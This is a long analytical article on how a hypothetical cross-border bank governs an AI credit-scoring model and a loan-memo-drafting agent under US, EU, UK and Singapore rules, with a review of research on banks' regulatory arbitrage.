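These duties start on 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), although some articles still give the old date. Under the Act, if a private company puts a high-risk system into service before then, the duties apply only once the company significantly changes the system's design. Ostrander therefore has a reason to install its next scoring model by November 2027, although the exemption may not last long if economic changes force the bank to redesign the model.

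Customers in Frankfurt have some protection before then. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Ostrander's arrangement is similar, since New York produces the score and Frankfurt relies on it. Where the GDPR permits such a decision because a contract requires it or the customer consented, the customer can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result.

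The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit goes further for most loans other than mortgages. It requires member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026, including a right to human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay. Postponing the AI Act therefore delays duties on testing and documentation more than it delays customers' rights.

In Germany, BaFin, the national financial supervisor, enforces the Act for banks by default. Both BaFin and the European Central Bank (ECB) can ask about a scoring model without relying on the Act. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common guidance for the EU's bank supervisors, covered automated credit decisions in its 2020 guidelines on loan origination. It expects lenders to understand their models, prevent bias in them and check their results regularly. In July 2025 the ECB added machine learning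 to its guide on the models that banks use to calculate capital. It wants these models to be explainable, and complex only where better performance justifies it.

The EBA compared the AI Act with banking law and reported in November 2025 that it had found no significant contradictions. Four months later, the ECB warned about conflicting guidance. Both can be right, because the EBA compared the written rules while the ECB was concerned with how two authorities would apply them, and authorities can apply consistent rules in different ways.

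### The British definition of a model

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its closest counterpart to the American guidance is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The PRA published it in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. We assume that Ostrander's London subsidiary is one of them.

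The PRA started with much the same ideas as the 2011 American guidance. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs poorly. But the American definition of a model requires a quantitative estimate, while the PRA's wider definition also includes qualitative output. A credit memo is qualitative, so the agent most likely counts as a model in London, though it does not in New York.

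The PRA also wants a named senior manager to be responsible for the whole process, which gives its expectations more force even though they are not rules. When a bank ranks its models by risk, it should consider how easily people can explain them and whether the data or the designers' choices could introduce bias. Models from a supplier should meet the same validation standards as the bank's own. A subsidiary can use its parent's validation if the parent's practices meet the PRA's expectations. This could be awkward for Ostrander, because New York may have no validation of the agent to pass on if it follows the American guidance strictly.

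Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers. In 2025 it said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, such as its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. British data protection law separately requires firms to tell people about significant decisions that a computer makes alone, and to let them contest those decisions and have a person step in.

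### An international list of good practices

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises Ostrander there, has taken part in the main attempt to describe good practice across countries. It is a member of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and supervisors. American, British, EU, Hong Kong and Canadian authorities are also members.

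In June 2026 the FSB consulted on twelve "sound practices" for financial institutions that use AI. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) summarises them as covering board oversight of AI, model assessment and selection, data, explainability, human oversight and cyber risks, among other things. The FSB had published its final report by mid-October, according to a Bank of Japan notice (2026).

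The FSB did not intend its sound practices as an international standard, and its members still write guidance for their own banks. But the law firm Linklaters, in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, expects that supervisors may come to use the practices to judge whether banks meet duties they already have. If so, the voluntary practices could make supervisors' questions more alike without any country changing its law, but they would do less to reduce differences in how hard supervisors press for answers.

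### Ostrander's two systems in New York, Frankfurt and London

The scoring model is in scope everywhere. The dates in the table matter because much of the EU column describes duties that have not yet taken effect.

| Scoring model | United States | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope? | Yes, as a model | Yes, as a high-risk system when it scores individuals | Yes, as a model |
| Validation | Objective experts, normally before first use | EBA expects regular checks now; AI Act adds accuracy and bias duties from December 2027 | Independent, with more work for riskier models |
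| Explanation to customers | Main reasons for a refusal | Rights under privacy and consumer credit law; AI Act adds its own | Information about significant decisions made by computer alone |
| Human review | No general federal duty | On request in many cases now; trained overseers from December 2027 | On request for significant decisions made by computer alone |
| Documentation | "Adequate", with no fixed list | Detailed technical file and logs from December 2027 | Enough for an outside expert to understand the model |
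| Outside suppliers | Bank validates what it buys | Contracts must secure access and audit rights for important services | Same validation standards as for the bank's own models |
| Binding? | Model guidance no, reasons for refusal yes | Laws yes; supervisors must follow EBA guidelines or explain why not | PRA statement is an expectation; data protection law is binding |

The audit rights in the EU column come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on banks' technology risks that has applied since January 2025. The law also covers the agent's language model if Ostrander rents it from an AI company. The makers of such models have separate duties under the AI Act.

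Much depends on how the agent's memos end. The next table covers the case where the agent ends them by recommending whether to approve a consumer's loan, and a loan officer makes the final decision.

| Memo-drafting agent | United States | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope? | Outside SR 26-2; inside the OCC's framework if the bank has a national charter | Probably high-risk; probably not if it only copied out figures | Probably, as a model with qualitative output |
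| Validation | Bank decides; OCC examiners may ask about testing | Same as for the scoring model, from December 2027 | Independent, as for other models |
| Explanation to customers | Main reasons for a refusal | Same as for the scoring model if the memo shapes the decision | Depends on whether the officer really decides |
| Human review | OCC links it to the consequences of failure | Trained overseers from December 2027 | Loan officer's review would count if it is meaningful |
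| Documentation | OCC suggests recording purpose, access and limits | Technical file and logs from December 2027 | Same as for other models |
| Outside suppliers | Guidance under revision | Access and audit rights for important services | Same validation standards as for the bank's own models |
| Binding? | Framework no, reasons for refusal yes | Yes, once the duties start | PRA statement is an expectation |

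### Strictness, timing and conflict

Most of the differences are in strictness, so Ostrander could validate and document both systems in New York to European and British standards without breaking any American rule. The largest such difference concerns the agent. The PRA probably expects Ostrander to validate it, while the Federal Reserve's guidance leaves that decision to the bank. Validating the agent would cost money because there is no agreed method for validating a credit memo, but nothing in American guidance prevents the bank from trying.

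Other differences will shrink or change with time. The AI Act's main duties do not apply to a scoring model in Frankfurt until December 2027, while the PRA's expectations have applied in London since May 2024. The American agencies have not yet settled their guidance on suppliers, and their questions to the public about generative AI could lead to new guidance on agents. Ostrander has to decide now whether to design the agent for the American position as of December 2026 or for a guess at the position in 2028.

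Real conflicts are harder to find. The clearest risk is inside the EU, where BaFin and the ECB could give incompatible instructions about linked models. Secrecy could create another. American law treats a Federal Reserve examiner's findings as the Federal Reserve's property, and a bank generally needs the Federal Reserve's permission to pass them to a foreign authority. If BaFin demanded everything Ostrander knew about a fault in the scoring model, and some of that knowledge came from an American examination report, the bank could not hand over the report without that permission. The Federal Reserve could resolve the problem by agreeing to share the report.

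Bowman has called for more consistent expectations about AI across countries, especially where foreign supervisors' demands are "incompatible with home country expectations". She gave no example of such a demand in the speech. The documents on credit scoring and model testing contain many demands that would create extra work for an American bank, but few that would conflict with what its supervisors at home require.

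## How do cross-border banks reconcile those demands?

When supervisors' demands differ mainly in strictness, a bank can write one minimum standard for the whole group and let each subsidiary add what its own supervisor wants. Banks were trying to do this for their risk models before generative AI became a concern. In *National supervisors put pressure on global risk models*, an earlier Risk.net article, model managers at four cross-border groups said that some supervisors insisted on local governance of the models, and that supervisors disagreed about how large a local modelling team should be. The banks wanted a framework coherent enough to work as a global standard, but these demands made it harder to develop and manage models centrally.

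### The scoring model's route from New York to Frankfurt

Ostrander, the invented bank, would start with a group policy. Its head office in New York would define what counts as a model, sort models into tiers by the harm they could do, and set the minimum testing for each tier.

The bank has to decide how much to put in this minimum. If it used the British definition of a model everywhere, the agent that drafts credit memos would need validation in all four countries. If it kept the narrower American definition, only London would need a supplement covering the agent. Frankfurt's supplement would deal with the AI Act's duties, such as training the people who oversee the scoring model. Singapore might need one too, because the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 for AI risk management at all financial institutions, according to The Global City's industry report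 *AI in financial services* (2026).

New York then enters the scoring model in an inventory. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) let each legal entity keep its own inventory, but also call for a firm-wide inventory that shows which models depend on each other. Ostrander's entry should list every use of the scoring model. If New York changes how the model treats overtime pay, staff can see that the change will also affect loans in Frankfurt, London and Singapore.

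New York's validators test the model, mostly on American loans, and a group committee approves it. Frankfurt has to decide how much of this work it can reuse. The Prudential Regulation Authority lets a subsidiary rely on its parent group's validation under three conditions:

- The group's standards meet British expectations.
- The subsidiary has checked that the data and assumptions suit its own use of the model.
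- The testing is rigorous enough for the model's importance to the subsidiary on its own.

A footnote limits this concession to UK groups, so Ostrander's London subsidiary can't rely on it. The British authority has no jurisdiction over Frankfurt, but the conditions are still a sensible checklist there.

Suppose Frankfurt tests the model on 20,000 past German loans. The model predicts 400 defaults, or 2%, but there were actually 600. Frankfurt could ask New York to recalibrate the model for Germany, which means adjusting it so that predicted and actual default rates match. Ostrander would then have one approval procedure and two versions of the model, for reasons unrelated to differences in the law.

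The third condition matters because a use that looks minor to a group in New York can be very important to its Frankfurt subsidiary. If the model scores €2 billion of German loans, it covers 1% of a group loan book of €200 billion, but a quarter of the subsidiary's book if the subsidiary has lent €8 billion in total.

Next, Frankfurt's management adopts the group policy and approves the model in the subsidiary's own name. A decision in New York is not enough, because the subsidiary is a separate company with its own supervisors. According to PwC's 2026 paper *Every Model Matters*, German supervisors expect executives to know the strengths, weaknesses and limits of their bank's models. Frankfurt's managers may sign whatever head office sends them, so an examiner could ask whether they have ever refused a model or demanded a change.

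If New York runs the model on its own computers, the two companies also need a contract. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers suppliers inside a group as well as outside ones. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, notes that a bank must analyse the risks before it enters a new arrangement of this kind. Ostrander's contract should give Frankfurt access to logs and test results, a right to audit the service, and a fallback if the service fails. It should also require New York to announce changes in advance, so that New York can't retrain the model and leave Frankfurt lending with a version that nobody there has approved.

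After launch, the Frankfurt office keeps comparing predictions with results and reports problems to the New York office. If a supervisor in Frankfurt objects to a variable, Ostrander can remove it from the model everywhere or only in the German version, or stop using the model in Germany. The group's procedures enable it to do any of these but don't determine which it chooses.

### Three German banks' accounts

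Banks organise this work in different ways. Four employees of Commerzbank, Deka and KfW who work on model risk or AI wrote PwC's paper with two PwC consultants, so it is the banks' own account of their practices. It is also partly lobbying, because it asks regulators either to explain how banks should combine the AI Act with existing rules on models or to exempt finance from the Act's rules on model governance.

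Commerzbank, an international commercial bank, governs AI under the same framework as its other models. The risk department owns the AI policy, validates models independently and rates their risk. The inventory lists the system, the model and the use case separately, so the bank can classify each one. This would suit Ostrander well because it has one scoring model with several uses.

Deka, a securities services provider, deliberately runs two parallel systems. Wehn and Zirn, who work there, explain that changing a model can take a long time and may need a supervisor's approval, while AI applications must change quickly to stay competitive. Many of Deka's AI developers also work outside the specialist model teams. Deka therefore treats AI mainly as software, although Wehn and Zirn recommend using model validators' expertise for critical applications.

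Part of their argument relies on outdated wording. They quote the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which defined AI as "software", while the final Act defines it as a "machine-based system". Their main point still holds, because the Act's duties depend mostly on a system's purpose, while banking rules focus on the model.

KfW, a development bank, has separate guidelines for AI and for models, which refer to each other. It also keeps two inventories and compares them regularly. No single department is responsible for AI across the bank, because KfW thinks it is too early to centralise.

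The three banks have made different choices even though they share a home country and much of the same regulation, so foreign rules can't be the only reason banks organise AI differently. A bank's size, its type of business and the location of its developers matter too. WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management* describes a similar division across the industry, between banks that leave AI to specialist model teams and banks that want senior leaders to oversee it as a risk to the whole enterprise.

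Germany's rules also complicate Ostrander's policy because, like the American guidance, they define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates. So the memo-drafting agent would probably be a model in London but not in Frankfurt, where it could still be a high-risk AI system. A group inventory that recorded only "model" or "not a model" would be wrong in at least one country.

The paper contains very little about foreign subsidiaries. Commerzbank's head of model risk, Ahmed, writes that differences between countries' rules will affect how the bank uses AI, but does not describe how a foreign entity approves a model or what happens if it refuses to.

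### What surveys and supervisors have found

Most of the 44 banks that Risk.net surveyed about model risk in 2026 expect supervisors' scrutiny to ease in the United States and tighten in Europe, according to *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence*. These expectations don't measure what examiners are doing, but they matter to a bank designing a group standard. If Ostrander expects the gap to widen, applying European standards in New York will look increasingly expensive compared with putting them in a European supplement.

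The size of banks' model inventories helps explain why subsidiaries reuse their parents' work. *Model Risk*, Risk.net's collection of results from the study, reports that some banks' teams manage 25 to 74 models, while one very large American bank has between 2,500 and 4,999. If a bank had 3,000 models and three foreign subsidiaries each revalidated a tenth of them, they would add 900 validations. The study also found that model risk teams were getting more AI work without more resources.

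Many of the banks are building their governance of generative AI alongside model risk management, as Deka has done for AI in general. Most have set up AI governance committees, but responsibility is fragmented. The ECB's Machado said in February 2026 that supervisors kept finding banks that had divided responsibility for AI among IT, data science teams, business lines and control functions without making clear who was accountable. In a cross-border group, the division between parent and subsidiary adds to the problem. Teams in Frankfurt and New York might each assume that the other had tested the agent on German loan files.

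The ECB held workshops with 13 banks that used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half had created dedicated AI policies or committees. None let a model keep learning after deployment, so the model in use should stay the same as the one the bank approved. However, only a few had effectively applied their data management standards to AI. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample, and the ECB chose the banks from those that already reported using AI for these purposes.

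Governance also has to keep up with rapid adoption. In February, Machado said that more than 85% of large banks under European supervision used AI. By November, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), more than 90% used AI and 85% used generative AI.

The best figures on where groups keep their AI staff come from Luxembourg, where many financial companies belong to foreign groups. The financial supervisor and the central bank surveyed banks, payment companies, investment firms and fund managers there between June and August 2024. They received 461 responses, a response rate of 86%. CSSF and BCL's *Thematic review on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports where the institutions that used AI, or planned to try it within a year, had their data science teams:

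| Location of the data science team | Share of institutions |
|---|---|
| Group level only | 55% |
| Both group and local level | 5% |
| Local level only | 3% |

Most of the rest had no such team. Investment followed a similar pattern. Of all respondents, 46% said that investment in AI or distributed ledgers (the technology behind cryptocurrencies) took place only at group level, and 4% said it took place only locally.

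A subsidiary without its own data scientists will find it hard to check head office's work. The respondents also misclassified some systems under the AI Act. They rated 5% of their AI uses as high-risk, including some fraud detection systems and capital models, which the Act leaves out of that category. Over-classifying a system is legal but costs money, and a company that misunderstands the categories could also miss a high-risk system. The Act entered into force during the survey, so respondents may understand it better now.

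### Are banks levelling up on AI?

The Global City argues that the AI Act has in effect added a layer of regulation across whole financial companies, because running different AI systems in different countries is impractical. It gives no figures and names no bank. It also argues against laws with effects abroad, a position that gives a reason to emphasise the burden.

The Luxembourg figures are consistent with this claim but only weakly support it, because they show that groups centralise AI expertise, not that they apply the strictest rule everywhere. A central team in New York could build a model to American standards and leave the European subsidiaries to add whatever else European rules require.

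Record-keeping is a better test, because extending it to another country usually costs little. A third of banks in Risk.net's study kept no logs for their generative AI models, according to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*. Only one respondent, a specialist European lender, recorded and reviewed all the prompts and outputs of the generative models it used. This suggests that not all banks have adopted AI Act-style logging in advance. They are not necessarily resisting the Act, since many uses of generative AI are not high-risk and the duties for high-risk uses have not started yet.

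WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five banks in the same study used tools to monitor whether human checks on generative AI were effective. Six of the banks that answered were global systemically important banks, meaning their failure could threaten the world's financial system. Four of those six measured effectiveness with figures such as how many errors reviewers caught. The largest banks therefore seem to do more to evaluate human oversight, but foreign rules may have little to do with this, since these banks also have bigger budgets and closer supervision.

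*Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a Risk.net article from May 2026, reports that two large American banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, also validated generative AI by default, including assistants such as Copilot. This was before the American guidance changed in April 2026, so they may have been following the rules at home. Continuing after April would be better evidence that they apply a higher standard than their home supervisor asks for.

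Commerzbank plans to exclude regression models from its definition of AI, in line with the ECB's view. Its AI inventory has included these simple statistical models, and a bank that wanted to apply the broadest possible standard everywhere would have kept them in.

Banks therefore seem to share procedures across the group more readily than they adopt the strictest version of every requirement. But the evidence is thin, and much of it predates the duties that would reveal a difference.

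### Are they moving risky AI to lightly supervised entities?

Foreign banks have an opportunity for regulatory arbitrage because the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles do not apply to their London branches. If Ostrander moved its London lending from the subsidiary to a branch of the New York parent, the agent would fall outside both the British and the American guidance on models.

Ostrander would be unlikely to do this just to avoid validating one agent. It would have to move loans, staff and contracts, and a branch might not be able to serve the same customers. British data protection law would still apply, and the Federal Reserve could still act if the agent led to unsafe lending. The move would make more sense if the bank already had other reasons to use a branch, but then outsiders would find it hard to tell how much the AI rules had mattered.

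None of the surveys, workshops, speeches and banks' own accounts described above reports a bank that put a risky AI system in a particular entity to get lighter supervision. This is only weak evidence that banks don't do it, because such a move would barely show up in what banks and supervisors publish.

A bank's model inventory is an internal document. The Luxembourg authorities aggregated and anonymised their results. Institutions said they had developed 60% of their AI uses internally, but that figure doesn't separate the subsidiary's work from its parent's or show whether a system had previously been used in another country. The ECB publishes the share of banks that use AI, but not which subsidiary uses which system.

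The AI Act will fill only part of this gap. It provides for a public database in which providers register high-risk systems and name the EU countries where those systems are available. Private companies that only use a system don't have to register. The database could therefore show that Ostrander's New York parent provides a scoring model in Germany, but not that the Frankfurt subsidiary uses it, or that the bank has moved some of its German loans to another entity.

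To detect relocation, a researcher would need to know which entity ran each model, which entity signed the resulting loans and where the borrowers lived, before and after a rule change. A supervisor would have to piece this together for AI from banks' inventories and contracts. Economists have had much better data on lending itself.

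## Have banks moved risk to countries with weaker rules?

Banks have moved some risk to countries with weaker rules. They lend more, open more subsidiaries and book more loans there. Most measured effects are modest, and it is hard to prove that the rules caused them. Economists disagree about whether these moves did any harm.

### Lending grows faster where rules are lighter

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied the claims (loans, bonds and other assets) that banks from 26 countries held on 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. They compared countries' rules using indices of strictness that the economists Barth, Caprio and Levine had built from three worldwide surveys. In these surveys, national regulators answered more than 300 questions about how they regulate banks.

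On average, banks' claims on a foreign country grew by 2.9% a year. Growth was 0.77 percentage points lower where that country's capital rules were one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) stricter. If that difference lasted ten years, claims would grow by about 24% instead of 34%. When capital rules in the bank's home country were stricter by the same amount, foreign claims grew 1.05 points faster. The differences were similar but slightly larger for supervisors' legal powers.

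Weak rules alone did not attract much money, however. They attracted much more when the receiving country was developed, protected property and creditors well, and had good systems for sharing credit information. A bank gains little from light capital rules in a country where it cannot make borrowers repay. Creditors' rights also mattered more than bank rules. A one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' rights went with about 6 points more growth in lending from abroad, while having an independent bank supervisor went with 1.25 points less.

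These figures do not show which part of a bank made the loans, as Demirgüç-Kunt, Horváth and Huizinga (2023) point out in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Loan Location Decisions by Multinational Banks*. If Ostrander, the invented bank, lends to a factory in Poland, the statistics record an American bank's claim on Poland whether the New York office or a Warsaw subsidiary made the loan. Polish capital rules would apply only to the subsidiary. A bank that lends more in Poland and less in Germany has also changed its borrowers, so the shift is not clearly regulatory arbitrage in the narrow sense.

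### Why it is hard to blame the rules

Governments change bank rules in response to what banks do, which makes the effect of the rules on lending hard to measure. If a government tightens the rules during a lending boom that then ends by itself, the data will show stricter rules followed by less lending, even if the rules had no effect. But if governments tend to tighten in the middle of booms, strict rules will coincide with fast lending, and the data will understate the rules' effect.

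Countries with light rules also differ from others in ways that matter to banks. They may be growing faster or have less competition from local banks. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure. They can also compare each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything constant, such as its location. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from that of other changes made at the same time, as when a new government deregulates banks and cuts taxes in the same year.

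Houston and colleagues tried to solve these problems with instrumental variables, which affect lending only by affecting the rules. Researchers can use them to isolate the variation in rules that lending did not cause. The instruments included a country's latitude, its ethnic diversity and how long it had been independent. The results held up, and the instruments passed the standard statistical tests. It is still hard to believe that latitude affects foreign lending only through bank rules, and Houston and colleagues did not claim to have found the best possible instruments.

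The strictness indices are also flawed because they mostly measure what the law allows or requires. The index of supervisory power counts legal powers, such as whether the supervisor may replace a bank's directors, but not how often the supervisor uses them. The capital index covers rules such as whether banks must deduct certain losses from their capital, but not how much capital they must hold. A country with demanding laws and few bank examiners could therefore score as very strict, which makes supervisory arbitrage especially hard to detect. The surveys were also infrequent, so Houston and colleagues had to use three of them to cover twelve years.

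### Subsidiaries follow lighter rules, but branches mostly don't

Host countries' rules bind subsidiaries much more than branches. If banks choose countries for their light rules, host rules should affect where they put subsidiaries more than where they put branches.

Frame, Mihov and Sanz (2020) found roughly this in *Foreign Investment, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Risk of U.S. Banking Organizations*, using supervisors' records of the structure of American banking groups from 1995 to 2013. On average, a group had a 7% chance of having a subsidiary in a given country, and the chance was 1.2 percentage points higher where regulation and supervision were one standard deviation weaker. Out of 100 such countries, a group would have subsidiaries in about eight instead of seven. For branches, the relationship was weak and depended entirely on Great Britain, which had long been a centre of American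 banks' expansion abroad.

The contrast between subsidiaries and branches makes arbitrage more plausible, because many other attractions of a country, such as fast growth or a shared language, should draw both. But it does not show how much risk moved, because each subsidiary counts once, whatever its size. A parent bank that moves business abroad also remains under consolidated supervision at home.

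Temesvary (2015), in *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows*, also found that American banks were more likely to enter countries with laxer capital and disclosure rules. The data covered 82 banks between 2003 and 2013 and treated loans made directly from the United States and loans made by foreign affiliates separately.

The results on lending are less stable than those on entry. In the working paper, stricter capital rules and more powerful supervisors in the host country were both associated with more direct lending from the United States. More powerful supervisors were also associated with less lending by local affiliates. This looks like arbitrage in the narrow sense, since the banks kept serving the same country from a different legal entity. But in slides from April 2015, Temesvary reported that stricter host capital rules were associated with less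 direct lending and fewer new affiliates, and had no significant effect on lending by existing affiliates.

The host's capital rules do not apply to a loan made from New York, so banks would not escape them by cutting direct lending. Strict rules may make a country less attractive in general, or they may coincide with something else that banks dislike. The lack of a detected effect on affiliates is also weak evidence, because it rests on 437 observations, compared with 5,269 for direct lending, and a real effect could easily have been missed.

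More recent evidence supports the idea that banks swap one entity for another. Lloyd, Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2025), in *Financial-Services Trade Restrictions and Lending from an International Financial Centre*, studied how banks in a major financial centre responded when another country restricted trade in financial services. Banks that already had affiliates in that country sent those affiliates less money and lent more to its borrowers directly. Banks without affiliates there lent less.

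### Do banks take the risks abroad that they can't take at home?

In an article for the ECB's *Research Bulletin* (2012), the economist Alexander Popov set out three possibilities for how strict rules at home could affect a bank's foreign lending. The rules might make no difference, since host countries regulate foreign subsidiaries. They might make the bank more cautious abroad as well as at home, which would resemble levelling up. Or they might lead the bank to take risks abroad that it can no longer take at home.

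Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, studied 155 banks and 9,613 firms in 16 countries in central and eastern Europe. Western banks owned most of the banking system there, so firms in one country depended on lenders from several home countries. Banks that faced tighter limits on their activities at home, such as restrictions on selling insurance or investing in property, had lower lending standards abroad. The effect was stronger when the home supervisor was less efficient, and it did not depend on the host country's rules. Higher capital requirements at home had a similar but weaker effect.

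By contrast, banks from countries that made it harder for new competitors to enter had higher lending standards abroad. One explanation is that a bank with comfortable profits at home has more to lose from a reckless foreign loan. "Strict" regulation is therefore too broad a category to predict how much risk a bank will take abroad, since one kind was associated with more risk and another with less.

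Firms reported in surveys whether banks had turned them down or discouraged them from applying, but the researchers did not know which bank had accepted or refused each firm. They instead found out which banks had branches in each town and gave the town the average score of those banks' home countries (*When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, 2011 draft).

In the Estonian town of Kuresaare, for example, Swedbank had two branches and SEB and Nordea had one each. Swedbank and SEB have Swedish parents, and Nordea's was Finnish. Sweden scored 2 on an index of supervision and Finland scored 1, so the town's four branches averaged 1.75. In Lihula, where only Swedbank had branches, the score was 2. By comparing towns within the same country, the researchers removed the effects of anything that applied to all of Estonia, including its own bank rules.

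They counted a firm as risky if no outside auditor had checked its accounts, which was true of about half the firms. In the draft, an unaudited firm had a 6.9% lower probability of rejection if its local banks came from countries with fairly tight limits on activities (the 75th percentile) rather than fairly loose ones (the 25th). For audited firms, these limits made no difference.

However, an unaudited firm can still be a good borrower, and this measure does not show whether the loans went bad. The researchers also did not establish why standards fell. They suggest that banks might be making up for lost profits, but also that managers busy with problems at home might monitor their foreign offices less closely. Weaker monitoring would increase risk abroad without anyone having planned it.

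The results also depended somewhat on the sample and the method. An even earlier draft, *Bank Risk-Taking Abroad* (2011), used 13 countries and reached a different main conclusion. In the later draft, one version of the analysis implied that stricter capital rules at home, combined with weak supervision, cut an unaudited firm's chance of rejection by 58.6%. That effect is implausibly large and was statistically significant under only one of the three methods of weighting the banks. The finding about limits on activities deserves more confidence than the one about capital.

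### Which office makes the loan?

To detect arbitrage in the narrow sense, one would ideally see which of its offices a bank chose for each loan. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues came close to this with syndicated loans, which are large loans to which several banks each contribute a share. They had data on 214,230 shares from 42 banking groups between 1999 and 2014, including the country of the office that made each one. By adding records of the groups' subsidiaries, they could also see which other offices a group might have used.

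Suppose Ostrander has decided to take a share of a loan to a Brazilian mining company, and could make it from its office in New York, Frankfurt, London or Singapore. Each office has a weight, and its chance of making the loan is its weight divided by the sum of the four weights. Let *b* stand for everything about the mining company that makes the loan attractive, whichever office makes it. If the offices are otherwise equal, each has weight *b* and a 25% chance.

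Now suppose that Germany tightens its capital rules, which cuts Frankfurt's weight to 0.8*b*. Frankfurt's chance becomes

0.8*b* ÷ (*b* + *b* + *b* + 0.8*b*) = 0.8 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 21%.

The *b* drops out of the result because the mining company's risk, the state of Brazil's economy and Ostrander's eagerness to lend are the same for all four offices. This rules out many of the explanations that complicate studies of total lending.

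Using this method, Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues found that banks were less likely to lend from countries with stricter capital rules. The effect was larger for banking groups with little capital, which have the most to gain from lighter requirements, and for loans to riskier borrowers.

The effect was also larger when outsiders could easily learn about the borrower, for example because it had a credit rating. A nearby office often understands an obscure borrower better, and the bank loses that knowledge when it lends from elsewhere. The researchers therefore see a trade-off between lighter rules and better information. A bank that lends from the wrong office may also make worse decisions, a problem unrelated to the rules' original purpose.

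The method does not remove other differences between offices. London might have better loan specialists than Frankfurt, or lower taxes. The researchers adjusted for several such differences, including whether an office was in the borrower's country and whether the office's country specialised in the borrower's industry, but they could not adjust for everything. They also still relied on an index to measure strictness.

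The researchers found arbitrage between 1999 and 2006 but not between 2007 and 2014, which is perhaps their most important result. They attribute the change to banks holding more capital in the later period, so that local capital rules constrained them less. This fits their finding that groups with plenty of capital were less sensitive to the rules. But much else changed after the financial crisis, including how closely supervisors watched large banks.

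More recently, *Do capital requirements and their international differences affect banks' profitability?* (Buchholz, Loeffler and Sigel, 2025) found no evidence that higher requirements reduced the profits of American and European banks between 2019 and 2024. If strict rules barely affect profits, a bank has little reason to move a loan to avoid them. The paper adds, however, that differences between countries' requirements can have some influence on profits.

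### Comparing banks within one loan

*There Is No Planet B* (Benincasa, Kabaş and Ongena, 2025) makes a similar comparison between banks that share the same loan. It uses data on lenders in 39 countries and borrowers in 40 between 2007 and 2017 to study whether banks lend more abroad when their home country has a stricter climate policy.

Brazilian companies might ask British banks for more loans because they want a lender that knows about clean energy, which would make it look as if British policy had pushed the banks abroad. Comparing banks within the same syndicated loan reduces this problem, because a lead bank usually settles the amount and the interest rate with the borrower before the other banks join, and those banks deal with the borrower very little. If a British and an Australian bank take different shares of the same loan to a Brazilian company, the difference probably comes from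 the banks.

In 2015, Britain scored 35 points higher than Australia on an index of climate policy. The researchers estimate that this gap gave a British bank a 19.25% higher share of a cross-border loan than an Australian bank. The effect was larger when the borrower's country had laxer climate policy, and it disappeared when that country's policy was stricter than the bank's home policy. This pattern is hard to explain by strict countries having more international banks, because such banks should lend more to strict and lax countries alike. Banks from strict countries also lent less to carbon-intensive companies at home and more to those abroad.

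Tanaka (2023) of the Bank of England raised several objections to an earlier version. The index measures results such as emissions as well as policies. The original analysis used the level of policy at home, although the theory is about the difference in policy between two countries. If both tightened equally, their banks would have no reason to lend more to each other. The researchers had also argued that strict policy makes domestic lending less attractive, because banks in strict countries had more bad loans. Tanaka replied that those loans were probably old, and that strict policy could make new domestic loans safer.

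The 2025 version addresses some of these objections. It compares policy in the two countries directly, gets the same result with three other indices, and shows that the amounts lent rose along with the shares. Tanaka's doubt about the mechanism is harder to dismiss, although the shift of carbon-intensive lending from home to abroad supports the researchers' explanation.

Climate policy mainly restricts borrowers rather than banks. A British bank that lends to a Brazilian steelmaker instead of a British one has chosen a customer that climate policy affects less, but the bank is still subject to the same banking rules. The result therefore shows that banks' lending responds to differences in national policy, but not that banks move the same loan to a legal entity with weaker rules.

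### Did the moves do any harm?

Some rules are needlessly expensive, and a bank that avoids one may make useful loans that the rule would have prevented. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, tried to distinguish this benign arbitrage from the kind that lets banks take excessive risks. They examined 916 deals between 1995 and 2012 in which a bank bought a majority of a bank in another country, and compared them with 7,297 domestic deals.

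The buyers' home countries tended to have stricter rules than those of the banks they bought. To judge whether this was harmful, Karolyi and Taboada looked at share prices when the deals became public. The combined value of the two banks rose, and it rose more when the buyer's home country was stricter. Investors should have reacted badly if strict rules were driving buyers into reckless purchases. In a summary for LSE Business Review, Karolyi and Taboada add that buyers from strict countries did not necessarily choose the countries with the weakest regulation. Strict rules at home seem to have pushed buyers abroad more than lax rules elsewhere attracted them.

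They interpret the evidence as mostly benign. A takeover can even improve the acquired bank by bringing it into a group with a stricter home supervisor. This is another reason not to treat every purchase in a country with weaker rules as an escape from supervision.

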